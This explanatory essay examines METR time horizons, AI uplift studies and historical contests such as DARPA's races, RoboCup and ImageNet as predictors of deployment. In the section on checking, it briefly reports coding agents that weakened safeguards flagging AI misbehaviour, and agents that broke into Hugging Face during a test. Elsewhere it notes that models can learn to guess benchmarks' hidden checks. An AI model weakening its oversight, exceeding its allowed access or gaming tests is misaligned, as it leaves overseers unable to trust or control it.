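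### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and cybersecurity professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

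Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often read it as how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task has to be a single piece of work, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

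By May 2026 the best agents could do so many of the tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR then added harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. METR's original paper, from March 2025, had found a doubling time of about seven months, or just over threefold growth in a year.

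### What the 50% mark hides

Few employers would leave a job to someone who fails half the time, so a forecaster needs to know how much shorter the tasks must be for an agent to be dependable. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), and the length it can manage at a success rate P is

t = h × ln P ÷ ln 0.5

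For a 27-hour horizon, this gives 27 × 0.322 = 8.7 hours at 80% and 27 × 0.0145 = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes, at 99%.

METR's measured time horizons fall faster than constant risk would predict when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted, when METR published GPT-5's figures, that its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Constant risk would have given 44 minutes at 80%. The mismatch was larger for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR first put at 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Constant risk would have given 4 hours 40 minutes at 80%.

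The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant risk of failure would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. The agent also fails some short tasks every time, so its success rate climbs slowly as tasks get shorter.

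The same variety makes the agent more likely to succeed on long tasks. For a task of about nine hours, four times GPT-5's horizon, constant risk gives a 6% chance of success, while a curve through METR's two figures gives about 24%. An agent can therefore be useful on some very long tasks even if it fails some short ones.

If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for the best models of November 2026 as for GPT-5, their 27-hour horizon at 50% would mean about five hours at 80%. With the ratio from METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be about two hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could make the result unreliable.

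### Test tasks and real requests

METR designs its tasks to need no knowledge of a particular project, so that it can compare agents and people fairly. But most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours.

Someone who knows the project may need far less time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that METR's engineers solved some problems from its own software 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. A task listed at five hours could therefore take the person who would normally do it between 17 minutes and an hour.

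Witkin also quotes five differences between the tasks and real work that METR listed in its original paper. A program scores every task, and no other agents compete or cooperate with the one being tested. Few tasks require using a limited resource sparingly, and few punish a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. The Urban Challenge or a RoboCup match would have been much easier under the last two conditions.

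When METR divided its tasks by how closely they resembled messy real work, no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still struggle with real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of general AI capability.

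METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

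Part of the reason is that developers train the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can check a piece of code in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a research team chose a good direction. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

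### What happened to people's output

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

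METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up suggesting that newer models did speed developers up, but by then the method had stopped working well. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to help with, because they might have had to work without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than its data suggested. Many developers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer a useful measure.

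METR's next design avoids the first problem by giving everyone the same task and assigning the tool each person uses. In the pilot, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot was small, covered one task with an easily measured result, and compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI.

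The AI companies have measured their own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often its agents completed a research task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By these figures, the 50% horizon for real requests at OpenAI was below three hours in October, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the models differ and OpenAI estimated the human times instead of measuring them.

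Progress was still fast. The October agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than the March agents had on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could complete at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have almost quadrupled. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation.

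Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average time horizon doesn't show this difference, which a manager deciding what to delegate would most want to know.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output under several standard economic models. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Because coding is only part of a researcher's job, as reading scans is only part of a radiologist's, Kwa did not conclude that research output had also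 risen eightfold. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, though anything from 1.5 to 2.8 falls within the 95% confidence interval.

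Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

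Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also measured progress by benchmark scores. If those scores overstate improvement in real work, the assessment does too, regardless of how much AI helped the researchers.

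OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's staff still set priorities, judged results and decided which systems to release, so this counts as checked use in the terms applied to the earlier cases.

### Why people used agents that often failed

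Developers adopted coding agents when the agents still failed a large share of their tests, and a little arithmetic explains why. Suppose a task takes a developer H minutes by hand. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the developer does the task by hand. The expected time is

c + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H whenever p is greater than c/H. For a two-hour bug that takes 20 minutes to delegate and check, the agent only has to succeed more than one time in six.

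GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. At that success rate, the two-hour bug would take 100 minutes on average instead of 120. If maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, as in METR's study, the agent would save no time. At the best score a year later, 74.9%, it would save about 25 minutes per bug even with half of the passing patches rejected. These estimates fit the timing of adoption fairly well, since agents had spread to many GitHub projects by late 2025.

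The formula may also help explain why METR's developers slowed down. They knew their projects well, so H was small. If a developer can fix a bug in 20 minutes, and delegating and checking takes 15, an agent that succeeds half the time raises the average to 25 minutes. A newcomer who needs two hours to fix the bug would save 45 minutes on average with the same agent. METR's trial did not test this explanation, but the example shows how AI could slow experts down and still help newcomers.

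The calculation assumes that the developer catches every failure and that a failed attempt wastes only the time spent on it. These assumptions roughly hold when an agent edits a copy of the code and a person reads the changes before merging them. They don't hold for a driverless taxi, because a passenger can't inspect a trip through a junction and reject it before it happens. The taxi therefore had to be extremely reliable before its first unsupervised ride, while a coding agent could be useful at a success rate far too low for a car.

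### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Checking gets harder as agents produce more. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI notes that some of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. But researchers often run several agents at once, and nobody can follow them all closely.

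Suppose a team receives 100 changes a month from its agents, 30 of them are faulty, and its reviewers catch 90% of the faulty ones. Three faulty changes get through. If the team doubles the number of changes without adding reviewers, each change gets half as much attention. If the reviewers then catch only 80% of the 60 faulty changes, 12 get through, four times as many.

Longer tasks can also produce work that takes longer to check. A developer can read a ten-line bug fix in a few minutes, but a change that would take a person 27 hours to write may take hours to understand. If c grows along with H, delegation remains worthwhile only if the agent becomes more reliable or the developer checks less thoroughly. Developers under pressure to produce more may well check less thoroughly.

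It is also becoming less safe to assume that failed attempts do little harm, because agents increasingly work on systems that matter. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reviewing an agent's finished work does not prevent harm the agent does while working.

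### The argument over the graph

METR's chart of time horizons is among the most widely cited evidence about AI progress. Witkin thinks it is close to worthless, mainly because of how METR measured the time people take to do the tasks. METR recruited these people largely through its employees' professional networks. The original chart relied on 286 successful human attempts at 97 of its tasks, or about three per task. METR also paid people by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. About a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on already had public solutions.

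The objection about pay is weaker than it looks, because the fastest person on each task earned a bonus equal to the full hourly rate for the average time people spent on it. About three people did each task, so each had a fair chance of roughly doubling their pay by being quick. The small sample and people's unfamiliarity with the projects are more serious problems, since METR agrees that its timings are probably too long for people who do such work every day.

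METR usually replies that the trend matters more than the exact hours. If every human time were ten times too long, the 27-hour horizon would be 2.7 hours, but the doubling time would be unchanged. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would make up that tenfold difference in a year. Witkin answers that the error may not be the same for every task. Expertise might save proportionally more time on a ten-hour task than on a two-minute one, in which case the true trend would be slower.

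Two reanalyses have tested parts of this argument. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

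Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, look more impressive than it was. It can't explain the growth since then, which all took place above 30 minutes.

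The longest time horizons have the weakest support. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January included 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Its estimates were correspondingly imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after that estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her forecast was much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The comparison is loose because METR had moved to harder tasks by then, but she may have revised her forecast too soon in response to a noisy result.

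Naam (2026) raised a newer objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing the graph with companies' own data. He estimated METR-style horizons from models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. By his estimate, the best model in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours on the extrapolated trend but about 12 minutes at OpenAI, a gap of more than a hundredfold.

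The hundredfold gap mostly counts against the extrapolation. METR measured 27 hours at 50% success, and its 80% figure would be far lower. Using 80% also widens the gap, because OpenAI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. At 50%, the gap between METR's figure and OpenAI's is closer to tenfold, which is still large and supports Naam's main point that test horizons greatly overstate the length of real requests an agent can handle.

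Naam's critics have suggested that some requests inside companies are impossible to complete. Researchers often try things that turn out not to work. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate, and the 80% horizon would be meaningless. OpenAI could test this by giving skilled people a sample of the same requests and reporting how many they completed.

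## How competitions changed the dates they were taken to predict

Competitions help cause the deployments that people use them to predict. Companies hire the entrants, other teams buy the tools that entrants invent, and a good result attracts money and publicity. So the 13 years between the Urban Challenge in 2007 and the first public rides in driverless taxis don't show how long the taxis would have taken without the race. If the race saved five years, they would otherwise have arrived around 2025, 18 years after it.

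The lag in one case may not apply to another. If no company hires the entrants after a contest, the capability may take longer to reach real use, even if the technical progress was just as good.

### From the Urban Challenge to Google

Google co-founder Larry Page watched the 2007 Urban Challenge final. Just over a year later he asked Sebastian Thrun, a leader of Stanford's team, to start a self-driving car project. Thrun's first five hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge, according to New Equipment Digest (2017). They included Chris Urmson from the winning team and Mike Montemerlo, who had led Stanford's software work. In its October 2010 announcement, reproduced in Metasurfing (2010), Google wrote that it had gathered "some of the very best engineers from the DARPA Challenges".

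Google's founders also set the team a challenge of their own, which was to complete ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention (Waymo, *In the driver's seat*, 2020). By October 2010 the cars had driven more than 1,000 miles without intervention and more than 140,000 with slight human help (Carnegie Mellon University, 2010), ten years before driverless rides opened to the public.

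Google also had money to invest when the car industry was short of it. General Motors, the main sponsor of the team that won the 2007 race, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009. Anthony Tether, who ran DARPA during the races, thinks they showed that the technology was possible, after which "the Google people came in with the money". Carmakers followed later. The whole 2007 race had cost about $30 million, while Ford committed up to $1 billion to Argo AI, whose co-founder Bryan Salesky had led the software work on Boss, the winning car.

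Investment on that scale does not guarantee a product. In 2024 GM announced that it was closing its robotaxi business, Cruise, because of the time and money needed to expand it (Tech Brew, *Our self-driving future has yet to materialize. What’s next for AV tech?*).

Larry Burns, GM's head of research and planning in 2007, told New Equipment Digest that car executives had expected self-driving technology around 2030 to 2040, and that Google's founders had brought it forward "by at least a decade". Burns was a consultant to Waymo when he said this. He was also crediting Google's decision to invest, and the race was only one cause of that decision, so the effect of the race alone was smaller than his estimate.

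### A laser scanner built for the race

The clearest example of a tool that came out of the races is a spinning lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The inventor David Hall entered the 2005 desert race and found the available lidars inadequate because each scanned along a single line. He built one with 64 lasers on a head that turned 300 to 900 times a minute. It took a million measurements a second in every direction, compared with 5,000 for earlier systems, according to Route Fifty's *Engines of change* (2007).

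Hall's team came twelfth in 2005, after 26 miles. He then gave up racing to sell the scanner. His company, Velodyne, reports that five of the six finishers in 2007 carried one, and that Google's first self-driving prototype did too. A forecaster looking only at the 2005 rankings would have had no reason to notice Hall's team.

The races also showed how useful detailed maps could be. In 2005 several successful teams added aerial images and other public data to DARPA's rough map of the route, an idea Urmson describes as novel at the time. In 2007 the maps helped cars anticipate where other vehicles would go and which way to look at a junction. Google kept this approach but had to make its own maps by sending people to drive the roads first. Maps, which DARPA had supplied to make the course manageable, thus became part of the product, and the need for them is one reason driverless taxis have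 spread city by city.

Google's head start was greatest on the problems that the 2007 course had included. Its cars used many of the same kinds of sensors as Boss, but the team had to add a camera and new software to detect traffic lights and pedestrians. The 2007 course had no traffic lights or real pedestrians, though Tether recalls that DARPA had tested whether the cars would stop for dummies that looked like people.

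### The customer DARPA had in mind

DARPA ran the races for the armed forces, which missed Congress's target of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. They missed it even though remotely driven vehicles would apparently have counted, since the law, as DARPA quotes it, refers to "unmanned remotely controlled technology".

Few people had thought the target was realistic. In 2002, before the first race, the National Academies found it unclear whether the technology could meet the Army's schedule. *Senators Love Robots* (2006) reported that nobody had expected the military to meet such a target literally. The missed target is therefore weak evidence against the races.

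More telling, the military fell behind private companies that were using research it had paid for. Markoff reported this in 2013 in *US Military Lags in Push for Robotic Ground Vehicles* and attributed it to spending limits and technical difficulty. The Army had cancelled a planned unmanned vehicle and its navigation system in 2011, according to *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System*, a report by US government auditors. Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, later called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. In 2020 the Army's chief of staff was still telling senators that the service was "aggressively pursuing" unmanned ground vehicles, according to FedScoop.

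The Army also had a harder problem than the taxi companies, though the races gave both the same engineers and inventions. DARPA had chosen the 2005 route to represent supply missions, but the target covered combat vehicles. A taxi company can map a city in advance and avoid areas its cars can't handle, while an army often can't choose where it fights and faces enemies who will try to make its vehicles fail.

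### From robot soccer to warehouses

Kiva Systems, which made warehouse robots, also chose conditions that suited its machines. One of its founders, Raffaello D'Andrea, had overseen Cornell University's robot soccer team, which won four RoboCup titles, starting in 1999. Many of Kiva's early employees were RoboCup veterans. One former intern estimated that a third of its roughly 30 staff came from Cornell, according to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Pack and Play*. Another employee, who had been on a championship team, said that RoboCup had taught electrical, mechanical and software engineers to work together.

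Kiva's robots slid under sets of shelves, lifted them and carried them to a worker, who took out the items a customer had ordered. In *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008) report that workers typically became at least twice as productive because they no longer had to walk around the building. Kiva ran two pilots in 2005 and opened its first permanent installation in the summer of 2006, seven years after Cornell's first RoboCup title.

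Kiva's founders credit a "controlled, known environment" with making the system practical. The robots moved on a grid, had no opponents and didn't depend on one another to finish their tasks. Many of the AI methods were standard. The company also left the hardest part, picking up objects of different shapes, to people. Robots in RoboCup's household league were still very bad at this in 2017.

Amazon bought Kiva for $775 million in 2012. In June 2025 Amazon delivered its millionth robot to a warehouse, a count that includes several later types of machine, and robots now help with 75% of its orders, according to the company. Amazon introduced Vulcan, its first robot with a sense of touch, only in 2025. Vulcan can move objects around inside a shelf compartment, a handling skill that came about 19 years after the first permanent installation.

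Sources disagree on how much of this RoboCup caused. RoboCup's organisers claim that Kiva's basic technology was "born out of the Small Size League", one of the soccer competitions. Cornell Alumni Magazine more cautiously calls the soccer robots the warehouse robots' "spiritual ancestors", if not their direct technical ones. That fits the company's history better. Mick Mountz had the idea while working at Webvan, a failed online grocer, according to Robotics 24/7's *Kiva Systems Founders Share Company's Story at Robotics Invest Event in Boston*. Before D'Andrea joined them, he and Peter Wurman had already decided that central software would direct the robots by radio, according to The Robot Report. RoboCup mainly supplied people who knew how to build such a system.

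### The auction for AlexNet's creators

Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who created AlexNet, founded DNNresearch in 2012. Baidu offered $12 million for their work. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Hinton then held an auction by email from a hotel room near Lake Tahoe to see whether he could get more, and Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid. Google won and announced the purchase in March 2013 (University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013)). According to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, Google paid $44 million for the company, which had three employees and no product.

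Google's photo search, which used networks like AlexNet, came out two months later, so the three new employees are unlikely to have made much difference to it. Google's existing engineers could probably have built it from the published method. The hiring would have mattered more for later work. According to MIT Technology Review, Google had offered Hinton the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

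The contest also changed the equipment that researchers used. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that can do many calculations at once. NVIDIA, which makes these chips, reports that ImageNet entrants widely used them after 2012, including winning teams in 2013 and 2014. NVIDIA had an interest in making this claim, but it is consistent with the entrants' rapid switch to neural networks, which need a lot of computing power.

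### Training on tasks shaped like the test

Coding benchmarks affect progress more directly, because developers can train their models on similar tasks. According to Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), high scores attract users, so developers study what makes the benchmark's tasks hard and add training data that covers those difficulties. They also train models on tasks in the same format.

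This can speed up real progress. Fixing reported bugs is part of a programmer's job, and a model that has practised on thousands of them may well be better at it. But practice can also raise the score by teaching habits that help only on the test, such as guessing what its hidden checks require.

An evaluator can tell the two apart by running the old and new models on three groups of tasks with the same tools and time limits.

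| Where the new model does better | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only on the benchmark's own tasks | It has seen the answers, or its developers tuned it to those tasks |
| Also on new tasks in the same format | It has become better at that kind of work |
| Also on different work, such as building a feature with a company's private code | It has become better at programming more generally |

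The new tasks need a sound grader, or the model may exploit the same weaknesses again.

Microsoft suggests that a company start with five to ten tasks of its own. That is enough to notice that a model ignores the company's instructions, but far too few to measure a small improvement. If two models each succeed about half the time on separate sets of tasks, an evaluator needs about 770 tasks per model to measure the difference between their success rates to within five percentage points. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces that number.

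Benchmark scores carry some information about work the benchmarks didn't include, although Microsoft claims they carry none. In the same article, Microsoft recommends using scores to rule out weak models, which would make no sense if its claim were true. There is also evidence that models have improved on work outside the benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded increasingly often on requests from the company's own researchers during 2026.

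### Would it have happened anyway?

Google might have found good engineers without DARPA's races, and someone else might have invented a better lidar. DARPA acknowledges that the races' effect on deployment "isn't easy to quantify".

Some of the history supports the sceptic. Cars had driven thousands of miles with computer assistance by 1997. Google already knew several of its future engineers before the Urban Challenge, because Thrun, Montemerlo, Anthony Levandowski and Dmitri Dolgov had worked on a street-mapping project whose team it hired in 2007. Levandowski's start-up, 510 Systems, largely built Google's first self-driving car, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google’s First Self-Driving Car*. But many members of the mapping team had met at the 2005 desert race, where Thrun and Levandowski both had entries, so some of the credit given to the 2007 race belongs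 to the earlier one.

There is also good evidence that the races sped up progress on automated driving. Urmson reports that much of the work on automated road driving faded after a successful demonstration in 1997, and that DARPA's announcement revived it. He recalls that in 2003 most roboticists thought the desert race was "too hard". He built his career on the races, so he may overrate them, but DARPA's entry figures support his account. Of the 195 teams that applied in 2005, 160 were new. When Google revealed its project in 2010, Brad Ideas' *Google robocar breakthrough* noted that the cars had reached this level sooner than its author and many others had predicted.

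Hall's lidar is the strongest single piece of evidence that competitions changed the dates they were taken to predict, because he built it to solve a problem he met while preparing for the race. Five of the six finishers in 2007 used it, which suggests that they had no good alternative, although someone else might have invented a similar sensor for another purpose.

The case for RoboCup is weaker. Mountz had his idea without it, and he could have hired other engineers, though perhaps not as quickly.

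Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that AlexNet needed both the ImageNet photographs, released in 2009, and CUDA, the software announced in 2006 that let graphics processors do work other than graphics. Researchers could have used both without the ImageNet contest. The contest added a public comparison on the same photographs, and AlexNet's wide lead in it was hard to dismiss.

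None of this shows how many years a competition saved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Stories about successful technologies leave out contests that never led to a usable technology. A better study would list contests as organisers announce them, match each with a similar field that had no contest, and compare when the technologies came into use.

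## How well jumps in performance predicted deployment dates across the cases

Google offered photo search seven months after the ImageNet results that made AlexNet famous. Driverless taxis opened to the public 13 years after the Urban Challenge. A robot poured pancake mixture at RoboCup in 2011, and 15 years later nobody sells a robot that can do housework unaided. All three results looked like breakthroughs, so the size of the jump did not predict how long deployment would take. The features of the test were a better predictor, and three more contests help to show this because they combine those features differently.

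### Proteins, film ratings and a mock disaster

CASP is a contest, held every two years since 1994, for programs that predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, the units that make it up. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score is

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

Here P1 is the percentage of amino acids that the program puts within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured positions, P2 is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages were 70, 90, 98 and 100, the program would score 89.5. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurements. In November 2020 they announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 on nearly 100 targets.

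Biologists wanted what the contest had tested, the shape of a protein whose sequence they knew. In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold and about 350,000 predicted structures. A year later its database covered more than 200 million proteins, and over 500,000 researchers had used it. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, so biologists know which parts to check in the laboratory. The contest was a much weaker guide to when new medicines would arrive, because a drug company needs to know many things besides a protein's shape.

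The Netflix Prize began in 2006, when Netflix mostly rented DVDs by post. It offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. The measure of error was

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Netflix's system had an error of about 0.95 on a five-star scale, and the prize required an error of about 0.86. In *Big & Personal*, Amatriain, who worked at Netflix, describes what happened to the best entries. In 2007 the leading team cut the error by 8.43% with a blend of 107 algorithms, after more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix examined the two strongest algorithms, which together had an error of 0.88. That was about 7.5% below the error of Netflix's system, or roughly nine-tenths of the team's improvement. Engineers adapted the two algorithms to handle 5 billion ratings instead of the contest's 100 million and to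 take account of new ratings, then put them into service.

The team that won the million-dollar Netflix Prize in 2009 blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then it had become more interested in choosing and arranging the films on a customer's screen than in predicting ratings. People also rate films inconsistently, which limits how well any program can predict their ratings, and Amatriain thinks the prize threshold was fairly close to that limit.

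Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient measure as if it were what people care about. Netflix knew from the start that rating error was only a proxy, but an outsider who took the 2009 result as a sign of Netflix's next product would have been wrong.

DARPA created its Robotics Challenge in response to the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. In the June 2015 final, each of 23 robots had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a small vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Human operators guided the robots from out of sight, but DARPA repeatedly interrupted most of the communications link so the robots had to do some things on their own. A team from the South Korean university KAIST won by finishing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes, and two other teams also completed them all. Many robots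 fell over. Each team had only two runs, on a course without smoke, fire or radiation.

Eleven years after the 2015 contest, humanoid robots are still not regular equipment at disasters. DARPA has since held a contest for finding and assessing casualties. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the winners, from the University of Maryland, used drones and Spot, a four-legged robot. The robots that eventually help at disasters may look quite different from those that did well in 2015.

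### The lags compared

The table's markers of wide use are a million driverless rides a month, 200 million monthly users of Google Photos, traces of coding agents in 15 to 19% of GitHub projects, and 500,000 researchers using AlphaFold's database.

| Milestone | Checked use | First unsupervised use | Wide use | Best-documented forecast and its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | December 2018 (11 years) | October 2020 (13 years) | By April 2025 (17 years) | GM, 2008: driverless cars on the road around 2018. Two years too early, if taxis count |
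| AlexNet's ImageNet win, October 2012 | May 2013 (7 months) | By April 2016 (3½ years) | By May 2016 (3 years 7 months) | Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists in five to ten years. Roughly right on accuracy, wrong on jobs |
| Pancakes at RoboCup, 2011 | Late 2026 at the earliest (15 years) | Not yet | Not yet | RoboCup's founders: robots beat the human soccer champions by 2050. Still open |
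| 97% on SWE-bench Verified, September 2026 | By October 2025 (at least 11 months before the milestone) | No clear date | By October 2025 (at least 11 months before the milestone) | Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2025: agents may join the workforce that year. Disputed |
| AlphaFold 2 at CASP, November 2020 | July 2021 (8 months) | No clear date, since biologists can test predictions | July 2022 (20 months) | None with a date |
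| Netflix Prize, 2007 and 2009 | Two 2007 algorithms by 2013 (within 6 years), the 2009 blend never | Does not apply, since customers choose what to watch | Same as checked use | None with a date |
| Robotics Challenge, June 2015 | No regular use of humanoids | Not yet | Not yet | None with a date |

The negative lag for coding agents depends on the choice of milestone. If the milestone is August 2024, when the best score was 33.2%, the lag to wide use is positive, at about 14 months.

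Software also spreads faster than machines once it works. AlphaFold went from release to wide use in a year, because anyone with an internet connection could download a prediction. Waymo took about four and a half years to go from its first public driverless rides to a million rides a month, because it had to buy and equip cars and map each city.

### Which features go with long waits

A simple way to compare the cases is to give each milestone one point for every "yes" to these questions about the job people expected it to lead to:

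- Did the organisers leave out conditions that users could not avoid?
- Were there too few trials to estimate how often the system would fail?
- Do the system's actions change what it faces next?
- Did the test cover only a small part of the job?
- Could an error that nobody notices do serious harm?

| Milestone and expected job | Conditions left out | Too few trials | Interactive | Small part of the job | Serious harm | Points |
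|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Challenge, for taxis | Yes | Yes, one run per car | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| ImageNet, for photo search | No | No, 100,000 photographs | No | No | No | 0 |
| RoboCup pancakes, for housework | Yes | Yes, one demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, for programming | Yes | No, 500 tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| AlphaFold 2, for predicting structures | No | No, nearly 100 targets | No | No | No | 0 |
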